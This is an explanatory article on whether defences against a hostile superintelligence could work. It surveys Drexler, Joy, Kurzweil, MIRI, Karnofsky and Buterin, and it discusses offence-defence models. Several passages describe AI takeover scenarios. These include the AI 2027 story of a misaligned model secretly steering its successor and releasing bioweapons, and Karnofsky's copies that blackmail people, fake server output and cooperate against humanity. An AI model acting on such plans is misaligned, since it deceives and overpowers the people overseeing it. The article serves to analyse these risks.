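# Can Humanity Defend Itself Against Superintelligent AI? The Debate over Which Dangers Are Defensible

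## What is the disagreement about, and where did it begin?

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work. Since the 1980s, writers on technology have argued about what people could do if one proved hostile. Some think nobody could do anything by then, so all useful effort has to come earlier. Others think people could block at least some kinds of attack. The disagreement is partly about engineering (how far a virus spreads through filtered air, how many flaws a program contains) and partly about how much intelligence alone helps an attacker.

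### Four ways to deal with a dangerous AI

Suppose an AI might one day design a lethal virus and arrange its release. Four kinds of measures could keep that from ending in catastrophe.

Prevention stops anyone from building the AI, for example through a treaty that limits the most advanced computer chips. Alignment gives the AI aims that people can accept and that releasing a virus would not serve. Developers attempt this when they train a model to follow written principles. Containment keeps a dangerous AI from acting outside the place where it runs, for instance by running it on computers with no internet connection so that it cannot send an order to a laboratory. Defence uses measures in the wider world to make the attack fail or do less harm once the AI is acting. For example, air filters and ultraviolet lamps in public buildings slow the spread of an airborne virus, whoever made it.

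Defence is therefore what remains when the other three have failed. It also requires the least knowledge of the AI itself. An air filter, for example, works the same way whether a pathogen came from an AI, a terrorist or a bat.

In texts from around 2000, "transhuman intelligence" meant a mind, usually an AI, more capable than any human's. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described the goal of AI research as a "human-equivalent or transhuman mind." He thought such a mind might not stay near the human level for long, because it could improve its own design, add hardware, and run on transistors that switch far faster than neurons fire. The term therefore covered everything from a mind slightly better than a person's to one beyond comparison, and Yudkowsky warned designers to plan for the upper end.

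### Drexler's shields and Joy's answer

The idea of a purpose-built defence against runaway technology goes back to the American engineer K. Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced nanotechnology to a wide public. Drexler imagined assemblers, molecular machines that build objects, including copies of themselves, atom by atom. Artificial "bacteria" of this kind could spread like pollen and destroy the living world within days, an outcome nicknamed "grey goo". Drexler also worried that advanced AI might gather enough knowledge and power to displace people.

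Drexler first asked whether people could stop the research. A scientist who refrains leaves the work to others, and a country that bans it gives the lead to another country, perhaps a more repressive one. A worldwide ban has no natural boundary, because ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, and ordinary computing leads to AI in the same way. Inspectors can find a nuclear reactor, but not microscopic machines or a program in somebody's basement. Imposing a ban by force would mean conquering states with nuclear weapons and then monitoring the whole world indefinitely. Even a balance of power looked hopeless to him, because falling one day behind in weapons that copy themselves could be fatal.

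The remaining option was defence. Drexler proposed to delay the dangerous steps selectively, through sealed laboratories, deliberately limited assemblers and some secrecy, and to use the time to build "active shields", automated or semi-automated systems that protect without threatening anyone. His example is a set of anti-missile weapons in orbit that detects launches, determines whether they amount to a massive first strike, and fires only if they do. Its builders could even make it unable to tell one side's missiles from the other's, so that no general could use it to attack or to blockade space. It would then protect both countries much as a mountain range does. Against replicating machines, a shield would work as an immune system for the biosphere. The term "active shields" survives in the full title of *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a book chapter from the Foresight Institute, which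 Drexler founded.

Drexler was the leading advocate of shields in 1986, but for AI itself he relied mostly on a different method. He hoped engineers could make thinking machines trustworthy by building them from many independently designed parts that check one another, so that no single error would run through them all. In today's terms, that is closer to alignment than to defence.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reread Drexler in 1999 and found some of the safeguards naive. In a 2000 essay in *Wired*, Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together because the products of all three might copy themselves, and rejected shields against any of them. Joy objected that an immune system for the biosphere could develop an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere itself. Joy also thought these technologies were too powerful for anyone to build a shield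 in time, and expected the side effects of trying to be at least as dangerous as the original threat. Joy instead argued for relinquishment, a decision not to develop certain technologies or seek certain knowledge. As precedents, Joy cited the American decision to give up biological weapons without preconditions and the 1972 treaty that turned such restraint into international law.

Joy and Drexler agreed on more than their conclusions suggest. Joy conceded that the commercial and military uses of the new technologies are hard to separate, and that checking compliance with a ban would require inspection on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets. Drexler had dismissed a ban for nearly the same reasons. He thought a ban was nearly impossible and a shield merely hard, while Joy thought the reverse, though neither had much evidence about which was harder.

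In *Existential Risks*, the Oxford philosopher Bostrom (2002) made the worry about time more precise. A destructive nanobot, a microscopic robot, seemed to him considerably easier to develop than a worldwide shield against it, so there would probably be a period in which the weapon existed and the defence did not. He added that people have managed fires and epidemics by trial and error, but cannot manage these risks that way because nobody gets to learn from the first failure. His list of dangers has a separate entry for badly programmed superintelligence. That entry assumes the machine has the power to annihilate humanity and proposes no shield against it.

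Relinquishment drew objections from people who wanted the technologies. The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil answered Joy within months in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), calling the developments inevitable and asking for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. Yudkowsky put a minus sign beside relinquishment in a list of policies. He also told designers to assume that nobody can forcibly constrain an AI. In his view, measures that depend on the machine's limited intelligence, or on its believing something false, might work for a while but would then fail completely. He called the assumption "conservative". It was a margin of safety for people designing benevolent machines, not a finding that AI cannot be constrained.

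### Kurzweil's ladder

In a published talk, Kurzweil (2006) explained why AI differs from the other dangers. He ranked the threats so that each technology protects against the one below it. Nanotechnology guards against biological threats, because nanobots could destroy a rogue virus, and intelligent technology guards against rogue nanotechnology. But he could name nothing that would obviously guard against hostile intelligence greater than our own.

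The middle rung shows how Kurzweil reached that result. In his scenario, nanobots first spread everywhere, copying themselves with only one in a thousand trillion of the biosphere's carbon atoms so that nobody notices. On a signal, they multiply where they are and destroy the biosphere in about 90 minutes. It would be too late to start designing a defence then, so one must already be in place. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas had suggested a system that would detect hostile nanobots, quickly design an antidote and manufacture it in bulk, without any self-copying. Kurzweil expected this to work at first but fail as the hostile nanobots grew more intelligent, until the defence had to copy itself too. Joy's objection about autoimmune disease would then apply again. Kurzweil accepted this, but replied that people do get autoimmune diseases and still would not live long without an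 immune system.

Kurzweil concluded from such cases that "the solution has to be more intelligent than the challenge." Defenders can work toward this with lesser dangers, but not with superintelligent AI, which is by definition more intelligent than the people who must defend against it. Kurzweil told the audience that there is not much you can do if such a system is bent on your destruction.

Kurzweil's fallback was to argue that AI will grow out of human civilisation, in part by reverse-engineering biology, rather than arrive like an alien invasion. He expected it to run inside human bodies and brains until humans and machines form a single civilisation. If that civilisation practises openness, democracy and the free exchange of information, he argued, its machines should carry the same values. He admitted that this was not foolproof but called it the best that people can do. He offered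 no method for checking whether the machines had in fact taken on those values.

The ladder also treats hostile AI as a separate danger, above pathogens and nanobots, but an AI that sets out to kill people still needs a means of doing so, which may be a pathogen, the danger on the bottom rung. A large part of the present dispute is whether a defence against pathogens still holds when an AI far more intelligent than humans designs the pathogen. Kurzweil's rule does leave room for one defender against hostile AI, another AI that is at least as capable and on the human side.

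The Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with surviving dangerous technologies, has a programme that sounds like defence against AI but is a proposal for alignment, not a plan for a friendly machine to fight off hostile ones. *AIShield*, by Bach, Berleant, Potapov and other members of the foundation's advisory board, argues that the best defence against unfriendly AI is friendly AI, meaning an AI with a positive effect on humanity. Because people have only a limited ability to counter a superhuman AI, the paper argues, designers must make every such AI benevolent, ideally with empathy for human pain and hopes.

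In AIShield, Bach and colleagues doubt that the first human-level AI will be friendly. In case it isn't, they recommend giving AIs equal rights, watching advanced systems for signs of self-awareness, and treating animals more humanely to set an example. They say they do not know how to guard against an open contest between people and machines.

### *AI 2027* and Buterin's reply

Nanobots are now marginal to the debate, and a story about AI companies has replaced them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), first published on 3 April 2025, narrates the arrival of superhuman AI step by step. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario has two endings, a "slowdown", in which humans remain in control, and a "race".

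In the race ending, the fictional American company OpenBrain finds evidence in 2027 that its best model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its makers did not intend. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. An oversight committee votes six to four to keep using the model. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's own aims, and Agent-5 gains the government's trust through excellent advice and skilful but ordinary lobbying. During 2028 the United States and China build up arsenals and robot factories under their AIs' direction. In 2029 they make peace by replacing both systems with a joint one, Consensus-1, which is secretly a bargain between the two misaligned AIs. The robot economy then runs out of room to grow. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, triggers them with a chemical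 spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

The story's narrators place the last plausible chance of human control around the end of 2027, about two and a half years before the killing. By 2030 the takeover, meaning a gain of control that the rest of humanity cannot reverse, has already happened, so a defence against pathogens alone would counter only the final attack.

Kokotajlo and colleagues intended *AI 2027* as a prediction and recommend neither of its branches. They were also uncertain about the date. In a note added in November 2025, they explain that 2027 was their single most likely year when they published *AI 2027*; their median estimates at the time ranged from 2028 to 2035.

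Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, replied in July 2025 with *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025). He sets aside both how soon superintelligence will come and whether it is dangerous by default. He objects that in the scenario the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's economic and defensive powers stay roughly where they are. Kokotajlo and colleagues themselves expect cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029, and the uploading of human minds into computers. Buterin argues that people with such advanced medicine and manufacturing would be unlikely to face the attack of 2030 with the protections of 2025. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories, he argues, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

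Buterin describes the ease with which a leading AI could eliminate everyone else as a "knob" that people can adjust, and he makes specific claims about pathogens, computer security and persuasion. He also sets a modest standard of success. He thinks a full biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous, but a high probability that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position from trying one.

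Buterin's complaint is only partly fair to the scenario. Other people's technology does advance in it, but the new medicines and weapons come from the misaligned AIs. The second-strongest AI, which Buterin would have install air filters, makes a secret pact with the strongest. His case therefore requires the second-strongest AI to side with humans, as well as to be nearly as capable as the strongest. He concedes something close to this when he requires that the local authorities in charge of physical security, human or AI, not all be controlled by the attacker.

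The scenario's publisher, the AI Futures Project, has since tried a different assumption about the width of the gap. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) observes that several companies were close to the lead at the start of 2026, and gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only one month behind.

Buterin supports defence alongside alignment research, transparency rules for AI companies and efforts to slow the arrival of superintelligence, and he describes his own arguments as speculative. He disagrees with some advocates of AI safety about who should hold the technology. They want a careful developer to reach superintelligence well before anyone else, but Buterin fears that such a lead would leave nobody able to resist if that developer's AI turned out to be misaligned.

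### Three positions

Much of the present argument depends on what "defensible" means. A class of danger, such as pathogens or hacking, is defensible if affordable measures can prevent an attacker with a specified level of capability from using it to cause a catastrophe.

Some writers hold that nothing can be defended against a superintelligence, because it would find a way to attack that nobody had thought to guard against. Kurzweil's top rung is an early version of this view. If the view is right, money and talent should go to prevention or alignment, and work on defenses is mostly a distraction.

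Others, including Buterin, hold that humanity can defend against some classes of danger, and that blocking these is worth the effort even if the rest stay open. They have to make their case one class at a time and explain why blocking one route helps when the attacker can choose another. Buterin tries to explain this by appealing to deterrence.

One could also hold that defence is useful only for gaining time. Kurzweil remarked of nanotechnology that any particular protection works early but does not last. The same idea applies easily to AI, since filters and secure software might hold off systems somewhat beyond human ability and then fail against their successors. Whereas Drexler wanted delay so that people could build shields, this view holds that people should build shields to gain time to solve alignment or agree to a halt.

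## Why do some people think no defence against a superintelligence could work?

The fullest current case against defence comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI for two decades. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a chapter called "We'd Lose", and the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* describes trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs as "a dicey affair". MIRI's researchers make a shorter case in *The Problem* (2025), which was written separately from the book.

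The case combines four arguments, about intelligence, unforeseen routes of attack, speed and the finality of failure. They rest on different premises, so one can be wrong even if another is right. Holden Karnofsky has added a fifth argument that does not assume superintelligence.

### Must a defence be as intelligent as the attack?

*The Problem* offers a modern counterpart to Kurzweil's rule that the solution must be more intelligent than the challenge. MIRI asks readers to picture a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. They would add about two hundred years of scientific progress every week, and would beat the rest of the world for the same reason that a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one.

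The argument assumes that faster thinking turns into better technology at something like that rate, and that better technology decides the conflict. Neither assumption always holds. A padlock has no intelligence, but even a clever burglar has to break it. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, because the game is small enough for people to play perfectly too. Yudkowsky adds that this holds only while the machine stays inside the game. A program that could turn its transistors into a radio, get online and pay a bystander to punch its opponent would have many more options than the moves on the board.

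Even a superintelligence would have to obey the laws of physics. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, argues that people understand energy production so well that they have probably at least considered whatever a superintelligence would build. Physical limits offer some protection against fantastical weapons, but much less against a pathogen, which needs very little energy and breaks no physical law.

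Defenders also benefit because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Someone who could never find the two prime factors of a very large number can multiply them to confirm that they are right. A simple program can check a fully formal proof line by line, whoever wrote it. People could therefore use some designs from a smarter AI they don't trust, provided they can state exactly what each design must do.

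Yudkowsky's air conditioner example shows the limit of this. Someone in the eleventh century might understand cooling a house with river water, but would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a way to do it, because the sketch relies on facts that nobody then knew. They could find out that it works by running the machine, but people facing a hostile plan may find out only when the attack happens.

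### The route nobody foresaw

Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Belief in Intelligence* that a weak chess player can confidently predict that Garry Kasparov, then the best-known player in the world, will win, but cannot predict his next move, since doing so reliably would take Kasparov's skill. Similarly, a visitor driven to the airport by a local friend cannot guess the turns but knows where the car will end up. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point using the chess program Stockfish in the book's online answer to *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*

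This is a problem for defence because a list of possible attacks includes only those that people have guessed, and blocking them leaves any others open.

The prediction still requires knowing what the player wants and that the player is good enough to get it. A reader commenting on *Belief in Intelligence* compared Kasparov to a thermostat, which lets you predict a room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. That prediction can fail if the heater is too small for the house, because the room will stay cold in January however good the thermostat is. Kasparov's record shows that he was good enough to win at chess, but no AI has a comparable record of taking over a civilisation, so the claim that one could has to rest on argument. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions they leave open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed. Barnett,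 Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain more broadly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book lacks evidence.

MIRI's researchers think a superintelligence would have too many ways to attack for people to defend against them all. They think people could anticipate "a hundred different novel attack vectors" and still miss most of the possibilities. An AI could prepare many attacks at once and would need only one to work.

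The chance of a successful attack depends heavily on how many routes are open. Suppose each route has a 5 percent chance of success, independent of the others. With a hundred routes open, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. If defenders close ninety of them, it falls to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, which is much better though still terrible. If there are another thousand routes that nobody has thought of, however, closing those ninety achieves almost nothing, because at least one of the remaining routes is still almost certain to succeed.

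Whether attacks are independent of one another matters just as much. Attacks that look quite different may share a step, and defenders can block that step without foreseeing the rest of the plan. An air filter, for example, blocks a step that all airborne viruses share. The argument that an attacker could find an unforeseen route is therefore strongest against defences that depend on anticipating plans. It is weaker against defences that block a step every plan of a certain kind needs, although an attacker can still switch to a different kind of plan.

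### How fast could the attacker pull ahead?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that machines smart enough to improve themselves would quickly become far more intelligent than humans, as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. If that process took weeks, defences that take years to build would have to be in place before it began.

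MIRI's evidence for speed comes largely from games. In three days, AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to being able to beat any human. But a computer can simulate Go perfectly, so the program could play millions of practice games against itself without interacting with the outside world. No comparable simulator exists for a new virus or a factory.

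MIRI concedes that experiments take time. A car a hundred times faster would not make grocery shopping a hundred times faster, because traffic and the shopping itself would still take time. But MIRI argues that careful thinkers can manage with fewer tests. Google's programmers try several designs a day, while space probe designers plan at length and run cheap simulations. Every experiment would seem slow to a very fast mind, so it would work like the probe designers. It would also favour experiments on microorganisms and tiny machines, which finish sooner.

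This is a reasonable answer, though it doesn't include an estimate of the delay that would remain. An infection takes days to develop in a person, however fast its designer thinks. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson began a public debate with Yudkowsky about how fast AI would advance, and the question is still open. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence.

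### Only one try

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom observed that nobody learns from an extinction. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability*, develops the point through engineering failures. The Viking 1 lander on Mars could receive software updates by radio, so its engineers could fix mistakes from Earth. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so they could not send a correction and never regained contact.

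Yudkowsky is writing mainly about alignment, but another of the examples is about defence. In 1929, France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts. French planners left a gap at the Ardennes forest, which they expected to delay an invader for at least three days and probably a week, long enough to bring up troops. The German army crossed it faster than they expected in May 1940, and France fell. Although French soldiers could learn from losing skirmishes, France had no chance to build a better line after losing the war.

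The planners had considered the Ardennes route, though, and misjudged how quickly an army could cross it. Yudkowsky mentions war games whose warnings they ignored. They might have caught the mistake with more testing, or by paying more attention to the tests.

The usual objection is that people can practise on weaker AIs first. Yudkowsky answers that a weaker AI's good behaviour reveals little, because the AI cannot kill everyone and, if it reasons correctly, knows that it can't. Similarly, lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether you can trust them with a billion. Some commenters on *Irretrievability* accept that there will be a first critical try but dispute how much of the earlier learning will carry over to it. They point out that the essay gives no way to estimate this.

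Test results should carry over to a real attack better for some defences than for alignment. The ten-dollar loan fails as a test because the borrower may be waiting for a bigger prize, but an air filter has no motive to act differently later. If it removes particles of a certain size today, it will remove them during an attack, provided it is still running. However, testing the filter doesn't show whether the attacker will use the air at all.

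The one-try argument also applies to the attacker. Yudkowsky's third case is the Mars Observer, a probe that NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel vapours had leaked into its feed lines during eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics exactly and had planned for years, but its first attempt still failed. Yet MIRI expects a superintelligence to work the way probe designers do. A takeover would also be a first attempt, and if it failed visibly, people might shut the AI down. A far more capable planner would make fewer mistakes and could try several routes at once, but each extra attempt would give people another chance to notice. Buterin's hope of deterring an AI depends on this kind of risk.

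### Chess with missing pieces

People who argue that no defence could work often use chess as an analogy. MIRI quotes Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook and describes the world as "a larger chess board" on which machines will one day make the better moves. But chess players start with equal forces, whereas humanity would start with nearly all the armies, factories and power stations. A closer comparison is a game at odds, in which the stronger player starts without one of their pieces.

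*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, a 2023 post by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, describes playing the chess engine Stockfish with the engine's queen removed. Titotal, an amateur with an estimated rating of about 1100, far below master level, won by trading pieces at every opportunity. By the usual point values, titotal started with 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30, a lead of 30 percent. Trading all the bishops and knights would leave 27 points to 18, a lead of 50 percent, and give the computer far fewer pieces to set traps with.

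Readers of *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* on the forum LessWrong objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. Stockfish chooses moves as if the other side will find the best reply, so it doesn't play risky moves that rely on human mistakes. Developers have since built versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, that do. These versions are designed to play against a strong but fallible opponent, so they avoid exchanges and keep the position complicated. The project reports their results in *Fine-tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the bots, also reports results in forum posts, including *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) and *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*.

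| What the engine gives up | Time per player | Human side | Result for the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | Blitz | Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players, up to international master | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
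| Queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | Lost 14–20 |
| Queen | 5 minutes, plus 3 seconds a move | International master Levy Rozman | Lost 2–3 |

Material does offset skill, since the engine's results worsen as it gives up more. But the amount needed has risen sharply. Before these versions, the best result by an engine giving knight odds to grandmasters in official matches at the speed of the Lenderman games was 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses. Of the grandmasters and international masters who had tried the queen-for-knight challenge by March 2026, only Xiong had finished ahead. Kaufman wrote in *Queen for Knight challenge* that players below the level of FIDE master, a title under international master, generally cannot win a blitz match even with a full extra queen. Titotal's experiment had tested an engine that nobody had trained to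 play from behind. People could similarly overestimate their defences if they test them against an AI that is not trying to beat them.

More time to think also helps human players a great deal. At rook odds, the engine performed at a rating of 2909 in blitz against elite grandmasters and at 2321 in the long games in Jerusalem. In the Elo system, a gap of about 600 points corresponds to an expected score of roughly 97 percent for the stronger player. Kaufman estimates that in long games an international master rated about 2400 would break even with an extra rook, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 with an extra knight. Even then, humans have little room for error, as nobody in Jerusalem won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97 percent, as measured by a separate engine.

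Chess is a poor comparison because its rules are fixed. No player can invent a new piece, recruit the opponent's bishops or hide a rook until it is needed. An AI that began with few resources could try to do the equivalent of all three in the real world, and as one of titotal's readers pointed out, it would be foolish to declare war before it had done so. It also wouldn't have to wait its turn. The long games helped the humans partly because the engine couldn't move while they were thinking.

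Open rules help defenders too, because a government, unlike a losing chess player, can sometimes change them. Two of titotal's readers argued about Operation Bernhard, Nazi Germany's scheme to forge British banknotes. One thought that flooding Britain with forgeries could have wrecked its economy. The other replied that officials could have used tax and bank records to restore people's balances, and then issued a more secure note. The world is also less predictable than a chessboard. Because small errors grow, a far better mind might forecast next year's weather hardly any better than a meteorologist, and long plans for a takeover would face some of the same trouble.

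Moreover, humanity only has to avoid losing. Participants in the queen-for-knight challenge found it fairly easy to draw, because the engine repeated moves even when it was far behind. Outside chess, a standoff doesn't end the conflict, and the attacker can come back stronger.

### Winning by numbers

The argument made by Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, does not depend on superior intelligence. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, imagines an AI that can do anything a person working remotely can do, and no more. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky calculates, using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, that the computers that trained the first one could run several hundred million copies for a year. That would be more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed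 forces and about 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more efficiently, until there were billions of them.

In chess terms, Karnofsky's AIs play no better than people but acquire more pieces. The figure of several hundred million copies depends on how much computation it takes to train a system compared with running it, so a system that needs more computation for each hour of work would yield fewer copies. The more important assumption is that the copies cooperate against humanity. Karnofsky says openly that he is assuming this and leaves the reasons for other essays. He also uses it to answer people who expect rival companies' AIs to keep one another in check. If the AIs side together, what matters is their total strength against that of humans. Whether some of them would side with people instead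 is a separate question.

Karnofsky admits that a takeover would be harder because people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers stand if the threat became obvious. The AIs would therefore need a safe base first. They might persuade or blackmail people into renting property for them, fake the output of a company's servers while using them for something else, or make a deal with a government. He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from grumbling to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

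### Which premises carry the weight?

The one-try argument applies to any attacker capable of causing extinction, however intelligent it is. On its own, it justifies extreme caution but gives no reason to expect any particular defence to fail. That reason has to come from the argument about unforeseen routes of attack, so most of the case depends on that argument.

The argument is stronger the further ahead the attacker is. An AI somewhat better than the best human experts would probably use methods that experts can list, such as those Karnofsky describes. If it were as far ahead of us as the knowledge behind an air conditioner is of eleventh-century knowledge, nobody could say how many methods it might have. Defenders would then have to rely on physical limits and on steps that every attack of a given kind must take, without knowing whether they had identified every kind of attack.

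The speed of the rise determines how long people would face the first sort of attacker before the second. If the interval is a few weeks, defences suited to the first would help little. If it is several years, defenders can learn from failed attacks and use each new generation of AI to prepare for the next, as Buterin expects. A defence does not always have to match the attack in intelligence, but it is more likely to have to when each side must keep inventing responses to the other.

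MIRI concludes that the world must halt progress towards superintelligence, and its research leadership puts the chance of extinction without an aggressive policy response above 90 percent. Its arguments give good reason not to rely solely on defence against an AI with an enormous lead, but much less reason to leave the world undefended against one with a small lead. Karnofsky's argument shows that even an AI with a small lead might win, but its attack would need servers, money and human helpers, which people already know how to look for.

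## What would make one kind of danger defensible and another not?

Whether a kind of danger is defensible depends on how capable the attacker is. An email filter that blocks most scams written by people may still let through one written by an AI that has read the victim's correspondence.

### Which AI is the attacker?

Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* sorts several dozen possible catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and by who causes them, such as a careless programmer, a terrorist or the AI itself.

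Narrow AI, the lowest level, may be superhuman at one task, such as finding flaws in software, but cannot improve itself. Most catastrophes at this level start with people, such as someone who gives a robot army the wrong command or releases a computer virus that can write convincing emails. Young AI is slightly more capable than people, is already improving itself and must fight to survive. Turchin and Denkenberger call it "jailed" while its makers still control it, and "hidden" once it has escaped onto the internet but is too weak to take over. Mature AI has taken over the Earth. It might then pursue a harmful aim, go to war with another AI or stop working.

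They conclude that different catastrophes dominate at each level, so no single measure will prevent them all. They expect the danger to peak between the first self-improving AI and the moment an AI gains global power. Defence can help only until then, and a measure that works at one level may be useless at another. Watching known terrorists might prevent an attack with narrow AI, which needs a person to start it, but would do nothing about a hidden young AI. An air filter could help against both.

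The levels now look dated. Turchin and Denkenberger treated an AI that could trick people by email as a likely near-term form of narrow AI. In 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reported in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI had already led large-scale cyberattacks, some for state espionage. General-purpose models now do much of what the classification assigns to specialised ones, so an attacker may not fit neatly into one level.

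### Five tests

The most familiar test is the offence-defence balance, which is how much a defender must spend to cancel what an attacker spends. Humanity might withstand a bad ratio, because it would start with far more resources than an escaped AI. If people had a thousand times as much money as the AI, they could spend a hundred pounds to cancel each pound it spent on an attack. They could no longer do this if the AI's wealth grew more than tenfold while theirs stayed the same.

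It also matters whether a defence has to recognise the attack. Filtered air protects people from a virus nobody has identified, but a detector has to tell dangerous things from harmless ones. Suppose a laboratory supplier screens a million orders a year, ten of them dangerous, with a detector that catches 99 percent of the dangerous orders and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Staff would have to find about ten real threats among about 10,000 false alarms. A clever attacker could also get a copy of the detector and change the order until it passed. Changing a virus's genes doesn't help it get through a filter that stops particles by size, but the attacker could put a pathogen in food instead.

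Some defences could in principle be complete. A program contains a finite number of flaws, so defenders could find and fix them all. They could also prove mathematically that a certain kind of flaw is absent. But nobody could make people immune to all persuasion without also making them unable to learn from good arguments.

The speed of a defence matters most when an attack grows by itself. If the cases in an outbreak double every four days, they multiply 128-fold in four weeks. Amodei thinks the basic asymmetry in biology is that pathogens spread on their own, while people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment. Defences already in place, such as air filters, avoid much of this delay.

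In computing, quick repair can also discourage attacks. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models an attacker and a defender, one of whom commits before the other responds. The defender can spend extra money on faster discovery or faster repair. When attacks are very cheap, the defender does best by spending it all on repair. This shortens each break-in and makes attacking less worthwhile, so the attacker invests less and fewer break-ins succeed. The same might not hold for an AI that needed only a few minutes inside a system to copy itself elsewhere.

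Finally, a danger is easier to defend against if defenders can survive a partial failure. An air filter that misses some particles can still end an epidemic, because an outbreak dies out once each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. But a thief needs to steal a network's master password only once. The one-try argument is strongest for dangers like the stolen password, because people may have no time to learn from the failure.

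### What happens when both sides spend more?

If AI makes both attackers and defenders ten times better at finding software flaws, the balance between them can still shift, even though both have improved equally. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show why in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*

Garfinkel and Dafoe write A for what the attacker invests, D for what the defender invests and F(A, D) for the success that the attacker can expect. Some earlier scholars described the balance between attack and defense as a fixed ratio. If an attacker needs 3 million dollars to beat a defender who has spent 1 million, a fixed ratio implies that the attacker needs 6 million to beat a defender who has spent 2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe instead increase both investments in the same proportion and see how F changes. In their example, a country builds a wall along its border. A wall along half the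 border is nearly useless because the enemy can walk around it, so doubling its length makes it much more than twice as effective.

Their main example from computing concerns zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a system has N flaws, and each side finds one flaw for each unit of effort. The attacker finds A flaws, and the defender has missed a fraction (N − D)/N of them. As long as neither side's effort exceeds N, the expected number of zero-days is

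S = A × (N − D)/N.

If there are ten flaws and both sides put equal effort into finding them, the attacker has an average of 0.9 zero-days when each side finds one flaw, 2.5 when each finds five, 1.6 when each finds eight and none when each finds all ten. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

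They find the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion, and give four conditions that together are enough to produce it. First, a fully defended point must hold. Second, with enough money, the defender must be able to defend every point fully. Third, at lower spending, some points must be weak enough to exploit. Fourth, the overall attack must fail if it fails at every point, but succeed at least partly if it succeeds at any point. They suggest that France might have done better in 1940 if both sides had had twice the resources, because cost was a significant reason the Maginot Line had gaps.

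Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and half the interceptors miss, 5 missiles out of 10 get through, or 500 out of 1,000. The ship can't fill the sky with interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. If both sides' arsenals grow in the same proportion, the attacker always benefits.

The zero-day model assumes a fixed stock of flaws. In practice programmers keep adding new ones, so a defender reaches safety only by finding flaws faster than they appear. The model also assumes that attacker and defender search independently. If both use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens and attacks that trick people, such as fraudulent emails, for future work, so their result doesn't automatically extend to either.

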